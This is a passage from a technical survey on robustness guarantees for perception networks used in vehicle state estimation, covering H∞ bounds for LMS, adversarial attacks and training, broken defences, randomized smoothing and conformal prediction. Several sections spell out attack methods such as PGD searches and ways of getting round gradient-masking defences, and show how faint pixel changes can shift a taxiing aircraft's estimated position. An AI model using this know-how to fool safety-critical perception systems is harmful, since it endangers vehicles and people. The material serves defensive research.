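Recursive least squares, the Kalman filter for the same problem, has no such fixed limit. If every input is 1 and μ = 1, it predicts with the running average of the initial guess and all the targets so far. Its squared worst-case gain is 1.31 over two predictions and approaches 4 over long runs. LMS with the same μ, at the edge of the permitted range, predicts with the latest target alone and keeps a gain of 1. But averaging is much better against random noise. With unit variances, the mean squared error after about 100 targets is 0.01 for least squares and 1 for LMS. The Kalman and H∞ filters show the same trade-off in a milder form.

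Hassibi and colleagues compared recursive least squares and LMS over 50 observations with a single input that was randomly +1 or −1. At μ = 0.9, the worst-case gain of recursive least squares rose with the number of observations, while the gain of LMS stayed at 1. The worst disturbance for least squares opposed the true output early on and then died away, but the prediction error persisted. Hassibi and colleagues admit that such disturbances are contrived and may not occur in practice. At μ = 1.5, which breaks the learning-rate condition, LMS did significantly worse than least squares.

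### Backpropagation

With hidden layers, the output is a nonlinear function of the weights. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and the update has the same form as LMS, with this gradient in place of u(k). The gradient gives only a linear approximation to the output, so the proof has to treat the omitted curvature as a further disturbance. For a single weight, this disturbance is half the second derivative times the square of the weight error. If the second derivative is 1, a weight error of 0.1 adds 0.005, and a weight error of 10 adds 50.

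The theorem in *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation* is local. For any margin, however small, the squared gain stays below 1 plus that margin if the starting weights are close enough to the ideal ones and every target error is small enough. The learning rate must also be small compared with the inverse square of the gradient's length, and the examples must keep exercising every direction in the space of weights. If the starting weights are too far away or a target error is too large, training can get stuck in a local minimum and the gain can become arbitrarily large. There is no reason to expect random starting weights to be close enough.

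*H∞ Optimal Training Algorithms and their Relation to Backpropagation* (Hassibi and Kailath, 1995) derives training rules with a global guarantee, but each update needs all the previous weight estimates. An approximation that removes this requirement yields backpropagation. Hassibi and colleagues also say that their result is most applicable to systems that learn from live data they cannot store, such as noise cancellers. They contrast these with pattern recognition, where the designer retrains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples until the performance is good enough. Perception networks like TaxiNet's belong to pattern recognition, so the result is less applicable to them.

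### A gain of 1 and a one-metre error

Even a perfectly trained network is vulnerable to attack. Suppose the targets contain no errors and LMS has converged to the ideal weights θ, so the prediction error on every clean image is zero. An attacker who adds δ to the image changes the output by θᵀδ. The LMS inequality does not bound this change, because in its proof the inputs u(k) are known and the only disturbances are errors in the targets and the starting weights.

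θᵀδ can be large even when each pixel changes very little. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the ℓ2 gain from image to output is 1. Now suppose every pixel changes by 0.01, which is between two and three steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, and the sign of each change matches its weight, as in the four-pixel example. The output moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the output is a sideways position in metres, this hard-to-see change shifts it by two-thirds of the 1.5 m that Boeing allowed the taxiing aircraft.

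This doesn't contradict the ℓ2 gain of 1, since a change of 0.01 at 10,000 pixels has an ℓ2 norm of √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. With n inputs, an ℓ2 gain of g allows an ℓ∞ gain of up to g√n. The factor √n is about 1.7 for a vehicle with three conventional sensors, which a designer can more or less ignore, but it is 100 or more for a camera.

Two networks with the same ℓ2 gain can also differ greatly in their sensitivity to this attack. If the output depends on only 100 of the pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, the ℓ2 gain is again 1, but changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.1. Sensitivity under an ℓ∞ limit depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 100 in the first network and 10 in the second. A small ℓ2 gain is therefore weak evidence that a network resists faint changes spread over a whole image, and the designer has to bound the network in the norm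 that defines the perturbation set.

### Adversarial training

The more direct approach is to put the attacker into the training problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it as

choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest loss over all δ in S,

where S is the perturbation set, such as all changes of at most ε per pixel, and the loss measures how wrong the output is. This is a minimax problem like the estimator's, except that nature chooses a separate δ for each image and the designer then averages over images. A low average still permits a few images on which an attack does great damage.

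Training alternates between the two players. For each image, projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a damaging change. It starts at a random point in S, then repeatedly moves every pixel a fixed step in whichever direction increases the loss and clips any change that exceeds ε. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with ε set to 8 levels.

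If the training algorithm could find the largest loss for every image, a small value would prove that no change in S fools the network on those images. This kind of certainty is possible in the H∞ filter's game, where the cost J is a quadratic function of the disturbances. If J is never positive, it is also concave, so it has no local peaks that are lower than the highest one, and the designer can solve for the worst case with matrix algebra. A neural network's loss is not concave in the pixels, so a gradient search can stop at a local peak, and the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the largest loss.

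Two hidden units are enough to cause the problem. Suppose one pixel can change by any δ between −1 and 1, and the resulting error in the output is

max(0, −0.2δ) + max(0, 10(δ − 0.9)).

The largest error is 1.0, at δ = 1. A search that starts below zero moves left and stops at δ = −1, where the error is 0.2. Between 0 and 0.9 the slope is zero, so a search that starts there does not move. Only starting points above 0.9, which make up 5% of the range, lead to the maximum, and 20 random starts all miss it 36% of the time. If ten pixels each had to start in such a strip, a random start would succeed about once in 10¹³ attempts.

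Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that real networks are easier to deal with than this. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD, but conceded that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist. In their tests, measured robustness depended on how much computation the attack used. On handwritten digits, one trained network's accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

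Later evidence counts against the stronger reading of the conjecture. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared PGD with a gradient attack that adjusts its step size and uses a different loss. With the same number of steps, their attack reduced average accuracy across 43 networks to 48.5%, compared with 54.8% for the best fixed-step version of PGD with the usual loss.

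The theory behind the weight update also has a gap. The update relies on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst δ is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth function and the exact maximum, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues, 2019) proves that its training method converges to the robust optimum, but only for a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the perturbation. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, so the paper offers only experimental results for them.

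Adversarial training can also fail if the attack used in training is weak. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained against a single large gradient step instead of PGD learned to resist that step but had no robustness to PGD.

### Defences that did not last

Adversarial training has nevertheless held up better than most of its rivals. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all presented as robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, which stops a gradient search without removing the damaging inputs. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Its experiments did not invalidate the published claims for adversarial training.

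The repairs to the attacks were fairly simple. One type of defence cleans the image with an operation that has no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker uses the real operation to compute the output, but computes the gradient as if the operation left the image unchanged. If a defence alters the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a useless gradient. For example, the test is faulty if a single step does more damage than many steps, or if random guessing finds damaging inputs that the gradient search missed. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed that the absence of these signs does not prove robustness, because they do not cover every case of a useless gradient. Other researchers had begun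 to treat their absence as proof.

Better testing habits did not solve the problem either. By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an *adaptive* evaluation, meaning that its designers had tried attacks made specifically for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen such defences from the main machine-learning conferences and broke all of them using only known techniques. Most provided no robustness once properly attacked. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In several cases, adding the new defence to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone.

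Croce and Hein tried to take the designer's judgement out of the test with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings: two gradient searches, a method that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that uses no gradients. They applied it to more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks. They also explained one common cause of overestimates. When a classifier is extremely confident, the usual loss is so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, and PGD stops. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing its decisions.

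### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack has become a common reference test. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy figure, which can come from another attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the leaderboard as covering more than 120 networks. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum requirement rather than the strongest possible attack. It is designed for classifiers, since its attacks search for inputs that change the predicted class. An engineer testing a network that outputs a distance or an angle has to choose another objective, and earlier failed defences suggest that this choice is easy to get wrong.

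More recently, researchers have had AI agents write the attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. To build a test for agents, they searched more than 600,000 papers and found 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers. They added 24 tidier versions written for a self-study course. An agent receives the paper and the code and must produce images that defeat the defence. In the final version of the paper, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course versions but only 37% of the original research code.

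This partly answers Tramèr and colleagues, who concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The most recent model named in those results is Claude Opus 4, from 2025, so current agents may well do better. A defence that survives such an agent has passed one more test, but the agent may have failed because the code was untidy rather than because the defence is robust. The success rates therefore reflect the agents' ability more than the defences' robustness.

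*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that adversarial training remains empirically robust but scales poorly to larger models and does not carry over from one kind of perturbation to another. It finds no defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness across the attacks that matter for deployed systems.

Set-membership estimation needs an upper limit V on the perception error. Even an excellent attack gives only a lower limit on the worst-case error, so an engineer needs a certified bound to set V. Suppose the network is exact on clean images and the best available attack moves its output by 0.8 m. With K = 1 and a motion disturbance of at most 0.02 m per step, an engineer who sets V = 0.8 m would claim that the estimation error stays within 0.82 m. If someone later finds a change in the same perturbation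 set that moves the output by 1.3 m, the correct limit is at least 1.32 m.

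## What do probabilistic guarantees offer instead?

A deterministic verifier proves a bound on a network's output by working through its weights, which takes a great deal of computation for large networks. Two other methods only need to run the network, so they work for networks of any size, but their guarantees allow a small probability of failure. *Randomised smoothing* runs the network on many noisy copies of the input, combines the outputs, and bounds how far an attack can move the combined result. *Conformal prediction* measures the perception error on a set of images and derives an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability.

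### A vote among noisy copies

To smooth a classifier, the software makes many copies of an image and adds independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value in each copy. The network classifies each copy, and the most common class becomes the output.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives. If the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class with probability p, where p is more than one half, then no change to the image with an ℓ2 norm below

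σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The proof considers every network that chooses the winning class for a share p of the noisy copies of the original image, and finds the one most vulnerable to an attack δ. Adding δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the worst network chooses the winning class for the smallest possible share of the shifted cloud. It can be wrong on only a share 1 − p of the original cloud, so its wrong answers lie where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. For Gaussian noise, this relative density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud. The attack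 moves the centre |δ|/σ standard deviations towards the boundary, and the winning class keeps its majority until the centre crosses it. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the real network might be the worst one.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads a change of this size evenly over them alters each value by only 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one brightness step (1/255).

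On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained for a radius of 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49% of the test images, and correct on 67% regardless of certification. For a radius of 2, the certified figure fell to 19%. They had to train the networks on noisy images because networks trained only on clean images classify noisy ones badly.

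The software can't compute p exactly and has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Even if all n copies get the same class, p might be slightly below 1. At 99.9% confidence, the most that n unanimous votes can establish is that p is at least 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius however robust the network really is:

| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
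| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying one hour of video at 30 frames a second would take 137 days. Faster hardware helps, but *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still describes the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

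### Smoothing a position estimate

A perception network that outputs a position has no classes to vote on, but its outputs over the noisy copies can be averaged. The standard guarantee for this mean depends on the network's full output range. If the output can range from −10 to 10 m and the mean is 0, the guarantee allows an attack with an ℓ2 norm of σ to move the mean by up to 6.8 m, even if nearly all the noisy outputs lie within a few centimetres of each other.

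Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, used the median instead. For any threshold y, checking whether the output is below y is a two-class classification, so the argument about votes applies. If 84% of the noisy outputs for the original image are below y, an attack of size σ can reduce that share to 50% at worst, so the median is still no greater than y. In general, an attack with ℓ2 norm δ leaves the median between the Φ(−δ/σ) and Φ(δ/σ) percentiles of the noisy outputs for the original image. When δ equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If those outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, such an attack can move the median by at most 0.1 m.

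This suits a set-membership estimator because the bound is in metres and doesn't require a limit on the network's output. The vehicle has only the attacked image, but the original lies within δ of it, so percentiles computed from the attacked image also bound the median for the original. The estimator can therefore set a separate error limit for each frame, wider where noise scatters the outputs.

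The attack on the taxiing aircraft altered each of 128 pixels by at most 0.021, so its ℓ2 norm is at most 0.24. With σ = 0.25, the median would stay between the 17th and 83rd percentiles. Those percentiles are close together only if the network performs well under heavy noise, which would probably require retraining.

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on object detectors, which output the corner coordinates of a box around each object. They used 2,000 noisy copies per image and an ℓ2 limit of 0.36, equivalent to changing a single colour value by 92 levels. With no attack, average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false detections, was 48.7% for the original YOLOv3 detector and about 32% for the smoothed one. The certified average precision was about 4%, which they admit is far below what real applications need. Much of the gap between 32% and 4% may come from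 a loose bound, since the one attack they tried reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%.

Research on smoothing for numerical outputs continues. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies the mean of a network's noisy outputs, and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) also uses the mean, for networks that predict a path. The mean can also only be approximated from samples, and no finite sample can bound the error unless the outputs are limited in some way.

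### Faint changes over a whole image

Smoothing with Gaussian noise protects against changes that are small in the ℓ2 norm. For an image with d values, the certified ℓ∞ radius is only the certified ℓ2 radius divided by √d.

Other kinds of noise don't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers a network that classifies an image by the sum of its values. As in the four-pixel example, pushing every value the same way moves the sum √d times as far as independent noise of the same size. The paper proves that noise drawn independently for each value cannot avoid the factor √d, and that Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best result for a broad family of distributions. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends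 the argument to every noise distribution. To protect all possible networks against a fixed ε, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d.

To certify a change of 8 brightness levels in a 224 by 224 colour image with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, or five times the full range from black to white. But as Cohen and colleagues point out, an image with more pixels can tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels reduces a 224 by 224 image to 56 by 56 and divides the noise by four, so the larger image can take four times the noise, which cancels the growth in √d. With σ = 2 and p = 0.99, the certified change is about 3 levels, the same as for the 56 by 56 image with σ = 0.5. At the higher noise level, the network can make little use of fine detail, which is a serious loss if it needs that detail to locate a distant runway marking.

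*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies the noise in lower-dimensional spaces and uses the results to derive an ℓ2 certificate for the full image. The Blum result still applies to ℓ∞ certificates that assume nothing about the network, so improving them further requires some knowledge of the network's structure.

### From calibration errors to an interval

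Smoothing does not establish whether the output was right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over several decades, addresses that question.

The most common version, *split* conformal prediction, needs calibration images that were not used in training and for which the engineer knows the true positions. Suppose there are 99. The engineer runs the network on each and records the absolute perception error. For 90% coverage, the engineer takes the 90th smallest error, say 0.35 m. If the network outputs 1.20 m for a new image, the interval is 0.85 to 1.55 m.

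The guarantee follows from ranking the new image's error together with the other 99. If the new image is no different in kind from the calibration images, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true position. The argument works for any network and any distribution of errors. In general, with n calibration images and a permitted failure rate α, the engineer takes the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This rank must not exceed n, so α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

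The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from a particular set of 99 images can be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) corrects for this by taking a somewhat larger error from the list, so that coverage reaches the target for nearly all calibration sets.

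The average over images is harder to remove. Massena, Andéol and colleagues stress in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) that the failure rate is an average over all inputs. If 5% of a runway's images come from the dim early morning, a 95% guarantee can hold even if the interval misses the true position in every one of them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution.

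Statistical models can provide intervals that vary with the output if the engineer accepts their assumptions. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) fitted a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, to pairs of true and perceived states. For each new output, the model gives an ellipsoid that contains the true state with high probability if the model describes the perception error correctly.

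### Attacks and new environments

The counting argument requires the calibration errors and the new error to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) lists drift and correlation over time or space among the ways exchangeability can fail, and data from a camera on a moving vehicle can easily have both.

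An attacker breaks exchangeability deliberately. If an attack can move the network's output by 1 m in either direction, the attacker can choose the direction that increases the error. Every attacked image then has an error of at least 1 m, so an interval of ±0.35 m never contains the true position, and its coverage falls from 90% to zero.

*Robust* conformal prediction restores the guarantee for perturbations within a stated set. The simplest version widens the interval by a certified bound on how far an attack can move the output. If the clean error is at most 0.35 m with 90% probability and no allowed attack can move the output by more than 0.10 m, then an interval of ±0.45 m has at least 90% coverage under attack. Median smoothing can provide the 0.10 m bound if the engineer also calibrates on the smoothed outputs and adds the small failure probability from sampling to the 10% miscoverage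 rate. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues introduced the first such method in 2022, also using smoothing.

The early methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies to give usefully small prediction sets. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced this to one. The method adds noise once to every calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction. A prediction set either contains the true value or doesn't, so the smoothing theorem applies directly to coverage. An attack of ℓ2 norm r can reduce coverage from 1 − α to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, 90% coverage could fall to 78%, so guaranteeing 90% under attack requires calibrating for 96.3%.

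The ImageNet experiments used a large network that removes noise before classifying. Processing 5,000 images took under three minutes, compared with almost six hours for an earlier method with similar results. One pass per image took about 33 milliseconds, roughly the time between frames at 30 frames a second. But the guarantee holds only on average over the added noise, so an attacker can defeat the guarantee if the software reuses noise the attacker knows. The prediction sets also vary more from one noise draw to the next.

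Massena and colleagues found that a published lower bound on the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction under attack was incorrect, and that a later paper had repeated the mistake. Their corrected bound requires extra images not used for calibration, and it holds for all attack sizes at once. They also use networks trained to limit how fast the output can change with the input, so computing how much to widen the prediction sets takes little computation.

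None of these repairs covers a new environment, because an image of fog or a resurfaced runway may be far in ℓ2 distance from every calibration image. According to *When Environments Shift* (2026), a planner can't directly use its old calibration data after changes in, for example, traffic density or road visibility. Robust versions for this case assume a limit on how much the new distribution differs from the old one, much as distributionally robust filters do for noise, and somebody has to justify that limit. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) instead uses the robot's camera images to adapt the uncertainty in its predicted motion, without calibration data from the new environment. This works only if the images show the conditions that determine the error.

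### Failures per frame and per run

At 30 frames a second, an hour of video contains 108,000 frames, so a guarantee of 99.9% per frame still allows about 108 expected failures an hour. Failures caused by poor visibility or an unusual stretch of runway tend to occur together. If all 108 occurred in a row, they would last 3.6 seconds, long enough to affect an estimator that would have rejected a single bad frame.

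Lowering the failure rate is much easier for smoothing than for conformal prediction. In smoothing, the probability of failure comes from the noise that the software adds. With 100,000 unanimous copies and σ = 0.5, reducing the permitted failure rate from one in a thousand to one in ten million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 1.91 to 1.80. The chance of at least one failure in an hour is then about 1%. A conformal interval with the same failure rate needs at least ten million calibration images with known true positions.

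One solution is to calibrate on whole runs. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) records the estimation error throughout each calibration run and treats the sequence of errors as a single sample. If the score is the largest error in the run, the same counting argument gives a limit that, with probability 1 − α, holds at every sampled moment of a new run, however the errors within a run depend on each other. 99% coverage of runs can be guaranteed with 99 calibration runs, and 99.9% with 999. The limit is larger than a per-frame one because it has to cover the worst moment of nearly every run. The method also requires the true state to be available throughout calibration.

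*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) reduces this drawback by dividing the possible states into regions and computing a separate error limit for each, based on the largest error that occurs while a run is in that region. A network that performs badly only near a crossing runway then gets a loose limit there and a tighter one elsewhere. The method chooses the regions so that the limits together still give a guarantee for the whole run.

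Some current systems accept much weaker guarantees. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which plans a robot's movements from camera images, sets α to 0.1 in two test tasks and 0.4 in a third. It also calibrates on the expert demonstrations used to train its models, on the grounds that they resemble what the planner will encounter. Errors are usually smaller on training data than on new data, so the real coverage could be lower than stated.

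A whole-run guarantee also applies only to the controller that produced the calibration runs. If an engineer finds larger errors than expected and makes the controller more cautious, the vehicle follows different paths, the camera records different images, and the old error limit may no longer hold. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses a version of this problem by using ideas from robust conformal prediction to allow for the change in errors in advance. Without such an allowance, the engineer has to collect new runs after every change to the controller.

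## How does a bound on the network become a bound on the state?

An estimator can treat a perception network as a sensor whose error never exceeds a limit V. For the drifting sideways position used earlier, the estimation error then settles below a limit only slightly larger than V, and no other estimator can guarantee a much smaller error. V is therefore by far the most important number in the calculation. In practice, V usually depends on the vehicle's position, which in turn depends on the perception error.

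### Adding up the errors

Suppose tests on undisturbed images give an error of at most 0.10 m, and a verifier proves that no change in the perturbation set moves the output by more than 0.30 m. As in robust conformal prediction, the two limits add, so V = 0.40 m. Only the 0.30 m is proved, so the total is no more certain than the tests behind the 0.10 m.

The scalar filter's error then eventually stays within b = W/K + V, where W is the limit on the motion disturbance. For W = 0.02 m, b is 0.43 m at the Kalman gain of 0.618 and 0.42 m at K = 1. The filter's error equation also shows how quickly the error settles. At each step,

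|e(k+1)| ≤ (1 − K)|e(k)| + W + KV.

Subtracting b from both sides gives

|e(k+1)| − b ≤ (1 − K)(|e(k)| − b),

so any excess over b shrinks by the factor 1 − K at each step. At the lower gain, an initial error of 2 m comes within about 1 cm of b in five steps, or half a second. The limit is also exact, because a steady w of 0.02 m and a steady v of −0.40 m drive the error to b. With several state variables, a matrix takes the place of 1 − K, and its eigenvalues determine how quickly old errors die away.

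### What no estimator can avoid

Suppose an aircraft makes two runs. In the first, it rolls along a line 0.40 m left of the centreline, and the network's error is 0.40 m to the right. In the second, both directions are reversed. The network's output is zero at every step of both runs, so any estimator must give the same estimate in both. The true positions are 0.80 m apart, so the estimate is wrong by at least 0.40 m in at least one run. A longer recording doesn't help, because the outputs remain identical.

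A predictor must estimate the position before the next image arrives, which makes prediction slightly harder. If the aircraft drifts outwards by 0.02 m in the last step of each run, the two final positions are 0.84 m apart, but the measurements so far still agree. No predictor can therefore guarantee an error below 0.42 m, and K = 1 achieves this bound.

Further work on the estimator is nearly pointless in this example. Raising the gain from 0.618 to 1 lowers the limit by just over 1 cm, while using a network with a certified movement of 0.20 m instead of 0.30 m would lower it by 10 cm.

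The argument works only if both runs obey the dynamics and give the same readings on every sensor. For some quantities the dynamics rule this out. If a vehicle moves sideways at a constant unknown speed for ten seconds, the difference between the first and last readings is off by at most 0.80 m, so it determines the speed to within 0.08 m/s. The estimate improves the longer the vehicle keeps that speed, even though the network gets no more accurate.

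The dynamics can also help with position if something pulls the vehicle towards a known line. Suppose that, without steering, the vehicle loses a tenth of its offset at each step. A disturbance of 0.02 m per step can then hold it at most 0.20 m from the line, so an estimator that always output "on the line", without using the network, would eventually be within 0.20 m. A taxiing aircraft has no such tendency. Its controller steers it back, but the controller acts on the same readings in both runs, so it moves the aircraft equally in each and leaves the gap unchanged.

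A second position sensor helps if its error limit is smaller than the first sensor's. With a satellite receiver accurate to 0.25 m, two runs that agree on both sensors can be at most 0.50 m apart, and the best possible limit falls to 0.25 m. A second camera network with the same 0.40 m limit doesn't improve the worst case, because both networks can err in the same direction. A sensor that measures only movement, such as a wheel encoder, reduces W but can't detect a constant offset. If an attacker can completely falsify one of two sensors, comparing them doesn't reveal which one is wrong. With three sensors, the median is within 0.40 m of the truth as long as the other two stay within their limits.

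### When the error depends on the vehicle's position

A single V for every scene has to cover the worst one. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, instead let the limit grow with distance from the training data. They consider a vehicle with known linear dynamics and a camera whose image depends only on the vehicle's state. Within a radius r of each training position, they assume that the perception error changes by at most s metres for every metre of distance from that position. If the error at the training positions themselves is at most a, then

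perception error ≤ a + s × distance to the nearest training position.

The engineer has to estimate the slope s from additional images recorded around each training position. The steepest slope observed may be too low, because a steeper one could lie between the recorded positions. The paper therefore adds a margin that depends on the spacing of the samples and on a constant L, which limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby points. If the steepest observed slope is 0.20, the spacing is a tenth of the distance at which the true steepest slope occurs, and L is 0.5, the corrected slope is 0.20 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.27. The engineer has to assume L, because the samples can't establish it. The number of images needed also grows quickly with the number of state variables. A spacing of a tenth of the radius takes about 100 images per training position for two variables and 10,000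 for four.

The other half of the argument concerns how far perception errors move the vehicle. Suppose the training images come from the centreline, and the controller acts directly on the network's output, as TaxiNet's does, and removes a tenth of the measured offset at each step:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.1 (x(k) + v(k)) + w(k).

By the same reasoning as before, the vehicle settles within 0.02/0.1 = 0.20 m of the line, plus the largest perception error. In general,

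distance ≤ d + g × perception error,

where d is the distance that would remain with perfect perception and g is the gain from perception error to position. Here d is 0.20 m and g is 1. Substituting each inequality into the other gives

distance ≤ (d + ga)/(1 − gs)

perception error ≤ (a + sd)/(1 − gs),

provided that gs is less than 1. This is *small-gain* reasoning: an error that travels once round the loop must come back smaller than it started. The resulting distance must also be no greater than r, because the slope condition holds only within that radius. (The paper's theorem as printed leaves out the s in front of d, but the steps of its proof supply it.)

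With a = 0.10 m, the slope makes a large difference:

| Slope s | Largest distance from the line | Largest perception error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 m | 0.18 m |
| 0.6 | 0.75 m | 0.55 m |
| 0.9 | 3.0 m | 2.8 m |

If the engineer has checked the slope out to r = 1 m, the first two rows are guarantees and the third is not. The engineer can also cover attacks by adding the certified 0.30 m to a, provided that the certificate holds throughout the region. This doubles the distance in the first row to 0.75 m.

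The error limit holds only while the vehicle stays near the training positions, and the vehicle stays there only while the error limit holds. The proof avoids circularity by proceeding step by step in time, because the next position depends only on perception errors up to now. If the vehicle starts inside the region, the first error is within its limit, so the next position is also inside the region, and so on. The mutual dependence is still dangerous in practice, because if an assumption fails for long enough to push the vehicle beyond r, both limits fail together and the theorem does not guarantee that the vehicle will return.

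Dean, Matni and colleagues give a class of systems for which the small-gain condition, often considered too cautious, is necessary. For these systems, once g reaches 1/s, some error function with slope s prevents the loop from being stable. In the scalar example, this error function comes from a network that always outputs zero. Its error is −x, which has a slope of size 1, and no controller can correct an offset that never appears in the measurements. Other errors with a large slope do no harm. If a network exaggerates every offset by half, its error has a slope of 0.5, but the controller steers harder and keeps the vehicle closer to the line. The condition uses only the size of the slope, so it doesn't distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones.

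The paper's experiments used generated 64 by 64 images of a white circle and 800 by 600 dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. The simulated vehicle was a point mass moving in two dimensions. For the dashboard images, one perception method was a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched each image against a database of about 200. In sets of 200 runs, the controllers designed with the gain condition kept the vehicle near the training data. A controller built on a Kalman filter let it drift away until perception failed. A worst-case (minimax) controller that assumed errors of a fixed size also failed this way, because the real errors grew with distance from the training data and exceeded that size.

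### One limit for a whole region

Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, ask how much data it takes to guarantee a single error limit everywhere in a region. They first show why average accuracy is not enough. In their example, an unstable system has perception that is perfect throughout a range except at one point, where it outputs zero. It also outputs zero outside the range. The average error inside the range is zero, yet they construct a sequence of targets that takes the system to the bad point. The controller then applies the wrong command and the system reaches the edge of the range, where perception again outputs zero. From there the state grows without limit.

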